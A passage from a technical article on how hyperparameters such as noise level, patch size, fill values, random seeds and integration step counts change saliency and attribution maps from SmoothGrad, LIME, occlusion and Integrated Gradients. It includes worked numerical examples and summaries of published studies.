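The tennis ball demonstration comes from SAM, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2020 as the first systematic study of how settings affect attributions. Their main tests used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. Two were ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were "robust" versions of the same architectures, trained to resist small pixel changes designed to cause errors. The robust versions were less accurate, at 51% instead of 69% for GoogLeNet and 56% instead of 76% for ResNet-50.

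For each photograph, the researchers changed one setting at a time and compared the new map with a reference map. The table gives the average SSIM, one of their three similarity measures.

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion: patch of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
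| Occlusion: patch of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

On GoogLeNet, changing the random seed altered LIME's maps about as much as a tenfold change in patch size altered the occlusion maps. Running LIME on more altered copies of the image would reduce the seed's effect.

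Meaningful Perturbation's search may end at a different mask for each starting point. It runs for 300 steps by default, and running it for longer doesn't always improve the mask. For a photograph of a couch, the mask for the ordinary ResNet-50 looked stable after 209, 379 and 409 steps but noisy after 289 and 449. The mask for the robust ResNet-50 settled after about 10 steps. A larger blur radius made the maps noisier and sparser for the ordinary model, but smoother and more concentrated for the robust one.

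Gradient-based maps were much more stable on the robust classifiers, as the rows for SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation (which uses gradients in its search) show. Methods that cover whole regions did not show the same advantage. Occlusion maps were less stable on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one when the patch size varied widely, and LIME was more stable on robust models by SSIM, but not by all three similarity measures. The researchers suggest that training against small pixel changes doesn't make a model robust to losing a whole patch. Users can't stabilise an existing model's explanation by explaining a robust model instead, because the robust one is a different model and makes more mistakes.

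A small change in the map can also have a large effect when people use it. Changing the patch size by one pixel left the maps very similar, but their localization error, which measures how badly a map locates the main object, varied by 9 percentage points for GoogLeNet and 12 for ResNet-50. The article's main text gives this variation as about 10% of the mean error, but the mean errors in its supplement are 35% and 46%, so the variation is about a quarter of the mean. This is probably because locating the object requires a cutoff between high and low scores, and a slight change in the scores can move many pixels across it.

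### How many segments, and what shape?

LIME users have to decide how many superpixels to cut a photograph into. Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of this choice with Insertion, a score for how quickly the model's output recovers as the highest-scoring pixels are added back to an empty image. Changing the number of superpixels made the average Insertion score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed did.

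That ratio of 130.5 is much too large for a single photograph, because the researchers averaged the scores over all the photographs before comparing settings, which mostly cancels errors from the seed. For one photograph, changing the seed typically moved the score by about 0.04. If those errors are independent, averaging over 1,735 photographs shrinks them to about 0.001. Changing the number of superpixels had 130.5 times that effect, or about 0.14. By this rough estimate, the number of superpixels matters at least three times as much as the seed for a single photograph.

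The number of superpixels also affects the estimation error. With 500 altered copies, there are ten copies per coefficient for 50 superpixels, but only about three for 150. Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining an image classifier’s decisions using generative models*, compared LIME maps made with different seeds and found an average SSIM of 0.553 with 50 superpixels and 0.163 with 150. Getting finer detail from LIME therefore requires more samples.

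Pihlgren and Främling tested the shape of the segments by recombining the parts of perturbation methods. They ran more than 300 combinations of segments, sampling schemes and attribution formulas on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three classifiers. The segments were either a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 superpixels. They assigned each segment's score either to the whole segment or, following RISE, to pixels in proportion to the soft mask, so that scores blended at the borders.

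Each map's rating is the average class probability when pixels are removed starting from the least important, minus the average when they are removed starting from the most important, so higher is better. The table gives averages in percentage points. "Prediction difference" is the average drop in output when a segment is hidden.

| Segments and scores | Prediction difference | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
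|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per segment | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, blended scores | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Superpixels, one score per segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels, blended scores | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Switching from the grid to superpixels raised the unblended scores by 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the four formulas differed by at most 1.3 points in any row. This supports the title's claim about segmentation. The evidence for its claim about smoothing is weaker, because blending added 1.6 to 2.1 points on the grid but only 0.5 to 0.8 on superpixels, which is less than the gap between the best and worst formulas.

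The formula also mattered much more when samples were scarce. With 50 random copies, RISE scored 16.0 and LIME 6.8. LIME then has to estimate up to 49 coefficients and a constant from 50 outputs, which leaves almost no extra outputs to average out the noise. With 400 copies, the formula made little difference. LIME scored 24.1 and RISE 22.9.

The sampling scheme also had a large effect. One scheme started with copies that hid very few segments or nearly all of them, much as Kernel SHAP does by default, and with 400 copies it never got beyond hiding or showing two segments at a time. With the same budget, SHAP scored 22.3 using random sampling and 17.3 using the ordered scheme. Kelodjou and colleagues had found that a stricter version of such an order made Kernel SHAP more repeatable on tabular data, but a repeatable map isn't necessarily faithful. The ordered scheme can miss the ball's effect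 on a model like the tennis-ball classifier, because copies that hide at most two tiles never hide the whole ball, and copies that show at most two usually show none of it.

Pihlgren and Främling used the same fill and almost the same number of segments throughout, so their results don't show how much those two settings matter.

### Choosing a fill

Suppose a flood detector scores a radar image by how much brighter the banks are than the river. Calm water looks dark in such images. With a brightness of 0.1 for the river and 0.6 for the banks, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Covering the whole river or both banks gives these attributions:

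| Fill | River | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the darkest value | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.35, halfway between river and banks | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6, the average of the banks | 0.5 | 0 |

A dark fill looks like water, so painting it over the river makes the river only slightly darker and raises the score. Painting it over the banks makes them look flooded and removes their contrast with the river. A fill that looks like the banks reverses the ranking. All three rows are exact, as with the baseline in Integrated Gradients.

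Schlegel and Hänsch found similar reversals in their real flood detector, trained on part of a set of about 450 radar images from eleven floods. They covered one region with each of five fills and measured how the predicted probability of water changed elsewhere. The fills were the darkest value, the background average, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the region's own pixels, shuffled.

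Filling regions with the darkest value gave nearly all of them positive scores, and land usually scored higher than water. Removing regions from the highest score down changed the network's predictions little until the removal reached the water. The map had therefore ranked less important regions above the ones that affected the predictions most. Filling with the background average gave maps that varied more from scene to scene. In images with wide rivers and a lot of water, this fill gave water positive scores and land negative ones. Shuffling the pixels gave the opposite signs on the same images.

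Shuffling keeps every brightness value but destroys their arrangement, which tests the network's use of edges and texture. The shuffled fill highlighted shorelines in particular. Both maps may accurately show what they measure, but a reader who sees only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. No single fill was the most faithful in every scene. The study covers one network and one data set, and the removal test used only 44 images.

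A fill can also create an off-distribution input, and the model's output may then be a poor measure of the hidden part's importance. When Agarwal and Nguyen ran a classifier on 100,000 grey-filled copies that LIME made from 200 photographs, the most common labels were "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". The probability of "dog" may therefore drop because the grey shapes look like a puzzle, not because the hidden part showed the dog.

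Blurring avoids hard grey shapes, but it leaves the colours and rough outlines in place, so a model that relies on them will hardly react. Agarwal and Nguyen tried another solution, a generative network that paints plausible content into the hole. With this fill, the labels of LIME's altered copies were spread almost evenly over many classes. Maps made with different random seeds also became more alike:

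| Method | SSIM with usual fill | SSIM with generated fill |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, 50 superpixels | 0.553 | 0.647 |
| LIME, 150 superpixels | 0.163 | 0.371 |

The gain is large for 150 superpixels, but at 0.371 the maps still differ a lot. Other methods gained less. For occlusion under different settings, SSIM rose from 0.698 to 0.781 while Spearman correlation fell from 0.404 to 0.317, so the maps looked more alike but their pixel rankings agreed less. For a version of Meaningful Perturbation, SSIM hardly changed.

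Better agreement between seeds shows that LIME's estimation error fell, but not that generated content is the right fill, because the new fill also changes the estimand. A grey fill corresponds to SHAP's single-baseline rule, while a generator comes closer to the conditional rule because it produces content that fits the visible part of the picture. If one of a dog's ears is hidden and the other is visible, the generator may paint the hidden ear back in. The model's output then stays the same, and the hidden ear receives no attribution even if the model used it. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a photograph of a nail, the probability fell only when the patch covered most of the nail.

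The generator could remove a bird from a photograph and paint a realistic background, but when it had to keep the bird and replace the background, it added feathers and beaks around the bird. LIME was more stable with a grey fill than with a generated one mainly on photographs of birds and medium-sized objects, so the best fill may depend on what the generator can paint well.

### Noise level and the number of noisy copies

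A model with a small ripple shows how SmoothGrad's noise level changes the estimand, while the number of noisy copies changes only the estimation error:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x).$$

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.1, but it dominates the gradient, which is 6 at $x = 0$ and −4 at $x = 0.063$. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ approaches $1 + 5e^{-1250\sigma^2}$ at $x = 0$ as the number of noisy copies grows.

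| Noise level $\sigma$ | Score with unlimited copies | Typical error with 50 copies | Typical error with 800 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.41 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

A score near 6 is useful for seeing how the model reacts to tiny changes, and a score near 1 for seeing the overall trend. Using more noisy copies can't turn one score into the other. Changing the noise level can also reverse the score's sign, as it does for $x^3 - x$.

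On images, users usually set the noise level as a share of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. Bansal and colleagues compared levels of 0.1 and 0.3 with a reference of 0.2. Raising the noise level made the maps noisier for the ordinary ResNet-50 and smoother for the robust one. In the photograph where the two models differed most, the average SSIM was 0.23 for the ordinary model and 0.85 for the robust one. One possible reason for the extra noise is that the ordinary model's gradients vary strongly from point to point, so a wider spread of copies can need more copies for the same precision.

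It is hard to judge by eye how many copies are enough. In an example from *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the map for a photograph of a dog stopped changing visibly after about 50 to 70 copies. But in the SAM study, GoogLeNet's maps made from 50 copies had an average SSIM of only 0.64 with those made from 100 to 800. Bansal and colleagues note that SmoothGrad maps can look stable while their pixel values still change.

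Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the remaining speckle to noisy pixels that leave the valid range. For example, half of the noise values added to a black pixel are negative, which pushes it below the minimum. In their test on 1,000 photographs with a noise level of 0.2, 12.6% of all noisy pixel values fell outside the range, and every photograph produced some. The training data contained no such values, and averaging more copies doesn't remove them.

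Their method, AdaptGrad, gives every pixel its own noise level, based on the distance $d$ to the nearer end of the range:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{erfinv}\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\big)} .$$

Here erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and $c$ is a confidence level, set to 0.95, which makes the denominator about 2.24. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a pixel with a value of 0.5 gets a noise level of 0.22, and one with a value of 0.9 gets 0.045. With SmoothGrad's fixed level of 0.2, 31% of the noisy copies of the brighter pixel would fall outside that range, compared with just over 1% with AdaptGrad.

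A pure black or white pixel has $d = 0$, so it gets no noise. Because the perturbation range depends on brightness, two parts of an object can get different amounts of noise if one is in shadow. AdaptGrad therefore changes the quantity being estimated as well as removing invalid values. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may keep more of the original gradient's noise, and that the choice of $c$ is still empirical.

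The evaluation of AdaptGrad mainly measured how sparse the maps are, meaning how much a few pixels dominate the scores. On the classifier VGG16, sparseness was 0.542 for plain gradients, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad. A sparse map is easier to read, but it can still highlight the wrong pixels. A photograph covered in noise is also unrealistic even if its pixel values stay within the valid range, because it looks unlike the training images.

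### When smoothing makes different models look alike

The SAM study also found that smoothing can make different models' saliency maps look more alike. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps for the ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps for the robust version. The maps became steadily more similar as the number of noisy copies increased from none to 800, with SSIM rising by a factor of up to 1.4 on average. Guided Backpropagation, which cleans up gradients by letting only positive signals through, raised SSIM from 0.239 to 0.377. A user could conclude that the two models work alike, although the robust one resists small pixel changes far better.

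Comparing the ripple model with the plain line $g(x) = x$, whose gradient is 1 everywhere, shows how this can happen. At zero, the ripple model's gradient is 6 and the line's is 1. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.05 gives 1.22 and 1, so it removes most of the feature that distinguishes the models.

SmoothGrad's defenders can reply that its map exactly describes a smoothed version of the model. In the limit of many noisy copies of the input, averaging the gradients gives the same result as averaging the model's outputs and then taking the gradient. Two models can have similar smoothed versions, in which case similar maps are correct. A map misleads only if the reader takes it to describe how the original model reacts to tiny changes.

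Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, treat the same effect as a benefit. By "stability" they mean that a map stays similar after the model is retrained on other data, not after a change of settings. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. Smoothing with a noise level of 0.15 raised the average SSIM between the gradient maps from 0.163 to 0.227 and doubled the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels from 0.061 to 0.122. Smoothing usually made maps from different architectures more similar too, although the SSIM between the gradient maps of two newer networks, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, stayed at 0.201.

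They also measured fidelity, defined as closeness to the unsmoothed gradient. Their upper bound on the loss of fidelity grows in proportion to the noise level, and the measured loss also grew with noise on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. This definition treats the unsmoothed gradient as the correct answer. In the ripple model, the change from 6 to 1.22 therefore counts as an error, even for a user who asked about the overall trend.

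Ye and Farnia recommend choosing the noise level by purpose. A doctor using a network to find signs of disease in scans wants patterns that would survive retraining, so more smoothing makes sense. An engineer investigating a misclassified photograph needs to know what this particular network did, including any quirks that another network wouldn't share, and heavy smoothing could hide the cause of the error.

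## How closely spaced must the gradient samples be?

SmoothGrad evaluates gradients at random points around the input, while Integrated Gradients (IG) evaluates them at chosen points along the line from the baseline to the input. IG needs more points when the gradient changes more quickly along that line.

Take a single feature that rises from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, with the model

$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}.$$

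The output climbs from 0 to 0.993, with nearly two thirds of the climb before $x = 0.2$, while the gradient falls from 5 to 0.034. Because the output has flattened out at the input, a plain gradient there gives a score of only 0.034 to the feature that produced the whole output. This effect is called gradient saturation.

IG's exact score is 0.993, the whole rise in the output. The sum that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for approximating it takes the gradient at the right end of each of $m$ equal intervals:

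$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the example, the sum is 0.034 with 1 step, 0.578 with 5, 0.766 with 10 and 0.944 with 50. All four sums are too low because the gradient keeps falling and is sampled at the right end of each interval, where it is lowest. With 50 steps the error is still 4.9%, just within the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues accept.

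### Saturated parts of the path

Image classifiers can also saturate early on the path, as the plot by Sturmfels and colleagues showed. The rest of the path adds little to the total but can still dominate the individual scores.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) showed this on the classifier Inception-v3 by splitting each path where the output reached 90% of its final value. The two parts gave very different maps. The map from the saturated part, after the split, looked noisier and was closer to the full IG map. Completeness holds for each part separately, so the saturated part's scores add up to only about a tenth of the output difference. They can dominate the full map only because large positive and negative scores cancel in the sum.

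Explaining the logit, the class score before softmax turns it into a probability, can reduce saturation. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), which proposes a new path method, uses the logit for this reason. If a logit rises in a straight line from 0 to 10, one step is enough to integrate it exactly, while the corresponding probability flattens out near 1. But the logit and the probability are different model outputs, so this choice changes the quantity being estimated as well as making it easier to compute.

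### Choosing an integration rule

The right-endpoint sum is only one way to approximate the integral. The table compares five rules on the same example, where the exact value is 0.993.

| Rule | Where it takes the gradients | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | start of each interval | 1.571 | 1.262 | 1.044 |
| Right | end of each interval | 0.578 | 0.766 | 0.944 |
| Midpoint | middle of each interval | 0.953 | 0.983 | 0.993 |
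| Trapezoid | both ends, averaged | 1.075 | 1.014 | 0.994 |
| Gauss-Legendre | unevenly spaced points with unequal weights | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The column headings give the number of intervals, or of points for Gauss-Legendre. The trapezoid rule needs one more gradient than the others.

Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, derive an approximate error bound for the left rule. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the gradient at position $\alpha$ on the path, multiplied by the feature's total change. If $R$ is the sum, $I$ the integral and $\alpha_i$ the sample positions, then

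$$|R - I| \lesssim \frac12 \sum_i |g'(\alpha_i)|\,(\alpha_{i+1} - \alpha_i)^2 .$$

The bound depends on the gradient's rate of change, $g'$, not its size. For the lender's linear model $g'$ is zero, so one step gives the exact answer. With $m$ even steps, the bound is roughly the average of $|g'|$ divided by $2m$. In the example that average is about 5, so the estimated error for 50 steps is 0.050. The actual error is 0.050 with the left rule and 0.049 with the right rule. A model that saturated ten times as fast, $1 - e^{-50x}$, would need about ten times as many steps.

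Doubling the number of steps halves the error of the left and right rules. The midpoint rule needs no more computation per step, but it is more accurate because the gradient is above its midpoint value in one half of each interval and below it in the other, so most of the error cancels. Going from 5 to 10 steps cuts its error from 0.040 to 0.010.

Gauss-Legendre sets both the positions and the weights of its points. *A Scalable Nonparametric Continuous-Time Survival Model through Numerical Quadrature* (2026) explains that $K$ points integrate every polynomial of degree up to $2K - 1$ exactly. Five points reduce the error in the example to about 0.000002. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this property to avoid integration error in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. They build a graph neural network from polynomial operations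 only, so the degree of its gradient has a known limit. With three of their polynomial blocks, four points give exact IG scores for the logit, apart from rounding.

Most networks aren't polynomials, and many use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and has a kink there. Consider $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from 0 to 3. The output rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat, so the gradient jumps from 1 to 0 a third of the way along the path. The exact score is 1, but Gauss-Legendre gives 1.07 with five points and 1.06 with ten. Its advantage depends on the gradient being smooth. (Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, use this function with an input of 2 and give the IG score as 2, but completeness requires 1.)

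Captum, a library for PyTorch, currently computes Integrated Gradients with the Gauss-Legendre rule and 50 steps by default. Seldon's library Alibi has the same defaults and also offers the other four rules. Xplique uses the trapezoid rule because its developers consider it more accurate than the left rule. An explanation reported as using 50 steps can therefore have an error of 5% or practically none, depending on the software and the model.

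### What the completeness error can miss

The completeness error is the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in the model's output. To see what it measures, take any rule with points $\alpha_k$ and weights $w_k$, and add up its scores $\hat\phi_i$ over all features:

$$\sum_i \hat\phi_i = \sum_k w_k \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\alpha_k} = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{df}{d\alpha}\bigg|_{\alpha_k}.$$

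The second step uses the chain rule. The last expression is the same integration rule applied to the slope of the output along the path, and the exact integral of that slope is $f(x) - f(x')$. The completeness error is therefore the integration error in the sum of the attributions.

Errors in individual scores can cancel in that total. For example, if the model is $g(x_1) - g(x_2)$, with the example function $g(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the exact scores are (0.993, −0.993), but five right-endpoint steps give (0.578, −0.578). Each score is 42% too small in magnitude, but the completeness error is zero because the scores still add up to the change in the output, which is zero. Swain and Singhi note that the completeness error is a lower bound on the true error, so a large value proves that there are too few steps, but a small value can't rule that out.

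Comparing individual scores at two step counts catches this failure. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) starts with 16 and 32 Gauss-Legendre points and goes on to 64 or 128 if necessary. It accepts the result when the absolute changes in the scores add up to no more than about 0.1% of the scores' total absolute value, plus 0.00001. Of the four protein calculations it reports, 32 points were enough for three, and the fourth used 64. The model $g(x_1) - g(x_2)$ would clearly fail this test, since going from 5 to 10 right-endpoint steps changes each score by 0.19.

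The comparison can also fail if both sets of samples miss the same part of the path. For $1 - e^{-500x}$, the right-endpoint sums with 16 and 32 steps are both almost zero, so they agree well enough to pass, although the true score is 1. The completeness error reveals the problem here, so it makes sense to use both checks. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* also uses both.

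### From 64 steps to 2,048

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) extends IG to the routes that a signal takes through a network's neurons. A pixel's IG score is the sum of the contributions of all the routes from that pixel. Liu and colleagues compared 64 steps with a reference of 512 on a small network for handwritten digits. The two settings shared more than 90% of the strongest routes on the vast majority of images, and the integration error at 64 steps was negligible for the study's purposes.

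The same test shows again that the completeness error can be small even when the steps are too far apart. With 8 steps, the contributions typically summed to within 1% of the change in output. But the study examined the routes through one neuron, which was active on 561 of the images. On 179 of those, the 8 steps missed its activity entirely, so all its routes had a contribution of exactly zero.

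For a larger image classifier, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Liu and colleagues used 512 steps. The completeness error for photographs of pill bottles was 1.8% with 128 steps, 0.9% with 256 and 0.2% with 512. They calculated these figures from the average over 50 photographs, so errors for single photographs may be larger.

*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explained a language model's uncertainty about an answer, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The study began with Expected Gradients and compared runs with different numbers of samples on four invented medical questions. With training prompts as references, the median rank correlation between the runs' token rankings was 0.995. But the token scores differed by a median of 16% relative to their overall size, and the completeness error was 0.065, above the tolerance of 0.01. A user who checked only the rankings would have wrongly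 concluded that the calculation had converged.

They then switched to IG and treated each reference separately. For one question with 128 references, they used 512 points for 123 of the references and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradients. This reduced the average completeness error per reference to 0.004. Checking each reference separately also prevented positive errors for some references from cancelling out negative errors for others.

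Another of their results shows a problem that more steps would not fix. In one question, adding a test result to the prompt lowered the uncertainty by 0.479. To run IG, they had to align the shorter prompt with the longer one, which changed the baseline so much that the difference became an increase of 0.003. The IG scores added up to this increase with an error of only 0.00001, so more steps would have made the explanation more precise, but for the wrong difference.

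These studies used different models, inputs and tolerances, so their step counts don't give a general rule for images or text. They do show that one model can need far more steps than another.

### Placing the samples better

Spacing the samples evenly is wasteful if the gradient changes quickly in one part of the path. Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, estimates the average of $|g'|$ along the path from 200 images, then chooses the sample positions that minimise the error bound. It uses the same positions for every other image. For IG with a black baseline, the gradient changes fastest about a tenth of the way along the path, where the image becomes bright enough for the model to recognise.

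The method was tested on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3. The table gives the average completeness error relative to the change in output. BlurIG is a variant of IG that follows a path of increasingly sharp images.

| Samples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, evenly spaced | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| IG with RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
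| BlurIG, evenly spaced | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| BlurIG with RiemannOpt | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |

BlurIG was as accurate with 16 samples as with 64 evenly spaced ones. The gain for IG was smaller and had disappeared by 128 samples, where the average error was still above 5%.

RiemannOpt optimises the left rule, but its tests don't include the midpoint or Gauss-Legendre rules. For $1 - e^{-5x}$ with ten steps, where the exact value is 0.993, the left rule gives 1.262 with even spacing and 1.177 with spacing that minimises the bound, while the midpoint rule gives 0.983 with even spacing. Switching from the left or right rule to a more accurate one is therefore worth trying before optimising the spacing.

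Moving the sample points changes only the accuracy of the estimate if each gradient is weighted by the width of its interval. If a program puts more points where the output rises steeply but takes a plain average of the gradients, the steep part counts for more and the estimand changes, however many points the program uses. Guided IG has a similar problem because its path depends on where it takes samples. Swain and Singhi suggest this as a possible reason why RiemannOpt hardly helped Guided IG.

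### Methods that give the gradients different weights

Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) is designed to give more weight to the steep part of the path. It multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output along the path, $df/d\alpha$, so saturated stretches contribute almost nothing. Walker and colleagues argue that gradients from a stretch where the output doesn't change can't explain the model's decision.

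For the two-feature model $1 - e^{-5x_1} + x_2$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (0.99, 1.00). The two features raise the output by almost the same amount, but the first acts early in the path and the second acts evenly along it. IDG gives (3.49, 1.99), which makes the first feature look much more important. Walker and colleagues say that IDG satisfies the same axioms as IG, but their formula violates completeness here, because the scores add up to 5.49 while the output rises by only 1.99.

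They also use adaptive sampling, which first measures the output at evenly spaced points and then takes more gradients where the output rises fastest. With 50 such samples, their IDG map for one photograph looked as good as a map from 600 evenly spaced ones. Adaptive sampling affects only accuracy, and they found it made little difference to ordinary IG.

In *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) average absolute gradients over random copies of a photograph instead of sampling along a path. Each pixel in a copy has, for example, a 70% chance of turning black. Like SmoothGrad's noise level, this probability is part of the definition of the quantity being estimated. They argue that the samples should look like natural images, and that removing pixels achieves this better than adding noise. Taken literally, though, this would mean drawing samples from all natural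 images, which would produce the same map for every photograph of a class.

On eight classifiers, their maps shared more information with the photographs than IG or SmoothGrad maps did, up to 5.7 times as much as IG's. This measure compares the map with the photograph, so a method that traced edges could also score well without reflecting what the model computes.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, claim that every step of the IG sum adds noise, even if the numerical error is negligible. They split each step along the path into a part that points along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. Moving at right angles to the gradient doesn't change the output, at least for a very small step, so they treat any scores from that part as noise. Their method keeps only the first part. If the output changes by $d$ during a step and the gradient is $g$, feature $i$ receives

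$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\;d .$$

The lender's model, $2x_1 + 5x_2 + 1$, is a useful test because IG has no integration error on it. For the applicant at (4, 2), compared with the average applicant at (3, 3), IG gives (2, −5). IDGI gives (−0.41, −2.59), so her income gets a negative score even though it raised her total. The "noise" that IDGI discards is (2.41, −2.41), which adds up to zero, but removing it hides that one feature helped her and the other hurt her.

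IDGI estimates a different quantity from ordinary IG. Like the entropy-regularized method of Myana and colleagues, it divides each change in output among the features according to the size of their gradients, ignoring how far each feature moved. By construction, its scores add up to the total change in output with any number of steps, so the completeness error can't show whether there were too few. Yang and colleagues report clearly better results than ordinary IG on tests with 11 image classifiers. Those results may be a good reason to use IDGI for saliency maps, but they don't show that it computes IG more accurately.

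### Models without gradients

A user who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs has to estimate the gradient from finite differences. The central difference changes a feature by $h$ in both directions:

$$\frac{f(x+h) - f(x-h)}{2h}.$$

For $x^3 - x$ at 0, the finite-difference estimate with step $h$ is $h^2 - 1$, while the true gradient is −1. The estimate is −0.99 for $h = 0.1$, 0 for $h = 1$ and +3 for $h = 2$. It is also the exact average of the gradient between $-h$ and $h$, so $h$ acts like SmoothGrad's noise level. The added $h^2$ is an error for somebody who wants the gradient at 0, but +3 is the correct value for somebody interested in realistic changes of size 2.

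A very small $h$ causes a different error because rounding can hide the change in the model's output. Suppose an online service rounds outputs to three decimals. With $h = 0.0004$, both outputs round to 0, so the estimated gradient is 0. With $h = 0.01$, the outputs are −0.010 and 0.010, and the estimate is −1.00. Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds, so $h$ can't shrink indefinitely even when the service returns every available digit.

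Finite differences also take a lot of computation, because they need two runs of the model per feature. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 runs, and IG with 50 steps takes about 15 million. For a table with ten columns, IG with 50 steps takes 1,000 runs.

Decision trees have no useful gradient. Suppose a tree outputs 1 for incomes above 3 and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. IG from an income of 2 to 4 gives a score of 0 unless a sample lands exactly on the jump, even though the output rises by 1. More steps don't help, because the theory behind IG assumes that the model changes smoothly enough for its gradients to add up to the change in output. Sarpong and Commey therefore list differentiability as a separate assumption for the methods that need it.

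A central difference for this tree is nonzero only if its interval crosses the jump. At an income of 4, it is 0 for $h = 0.5$, about 0.33 for $h = 1.5$ and about 0.17 for $h = 3$. Random forests combine many trees, so their output changes in many small steps. If the output rises by 0.1 every time a feature rises by 0.1, the overall slope is 1. With $h = 0.01$, the estimate is 5 if a step lies inside the interval and 0 if none does. The estimate stays close to 1 only when the interval spans many steps.

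SHAP avoids this problem because it compares outputs instead of adding up gradients. If the single baseline is an income of 2, SHAP gives the applicant's income the full score of 1, no matter where the jump lies between 2 and 4.

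## How much do these choices matter in language models?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that several of the studies below use, has 768 numbers per token. Gradient methods score each of these numbers and add up the scores to get one score per token.

Text is harder for these methods than photographs because tokens are discrete. Integrated Gradients (IG) follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph, but the midpoint between the embeddings of "not" and "quite" usually doesn't match any token, so no text could give the model that input. IG changes all the token embeddings together, so the model receives a whole sequence of these in-between points. The path then contains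 off-distribution inputs even if both ends are ordinary sentences.

SHAP and LIME don't need interpolated inputs, but they still need a replacement for each removed token. Deleting the token instead shifts the position of every later token, which changes more than the one word.

### Choosing a baseline for text

Suppose a sentiment model represents each word as one number and scores a phrase by multiplying the modifier's number by the adjective's. "Not" is −1, "quite" is 1, "good" is 1 and "bad" is −1, so "not good" scores −1. The table gives exact IG scores for several baselines, with made-up values for the padding symbol and the mean.

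| Baseline | Values | Score for "not" | Score for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Padding symbol | (0.3, 0.4) | −0.91 | −0.21 |
| Mean of all words in that position | (0.8, 0.2) | −1.08 | −0.08 |
| "quite good" | (1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| "not bad" | (−1, −1) | 0 | −2 |

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues usually use an all-zero vector as the baseline. Zero happens to be neutral in this small model, but in a real model, training doesn't normally give the zero vector any meaning.

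Padding symbols lengthen short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. Models normally ignore these symbols, so the symbols' embeddings may still hold their initial random values. The mean in the third row is more typical of real embeddings, but it usually isn't the embedding of any token, and it depends on whether common words count more than rare ones.

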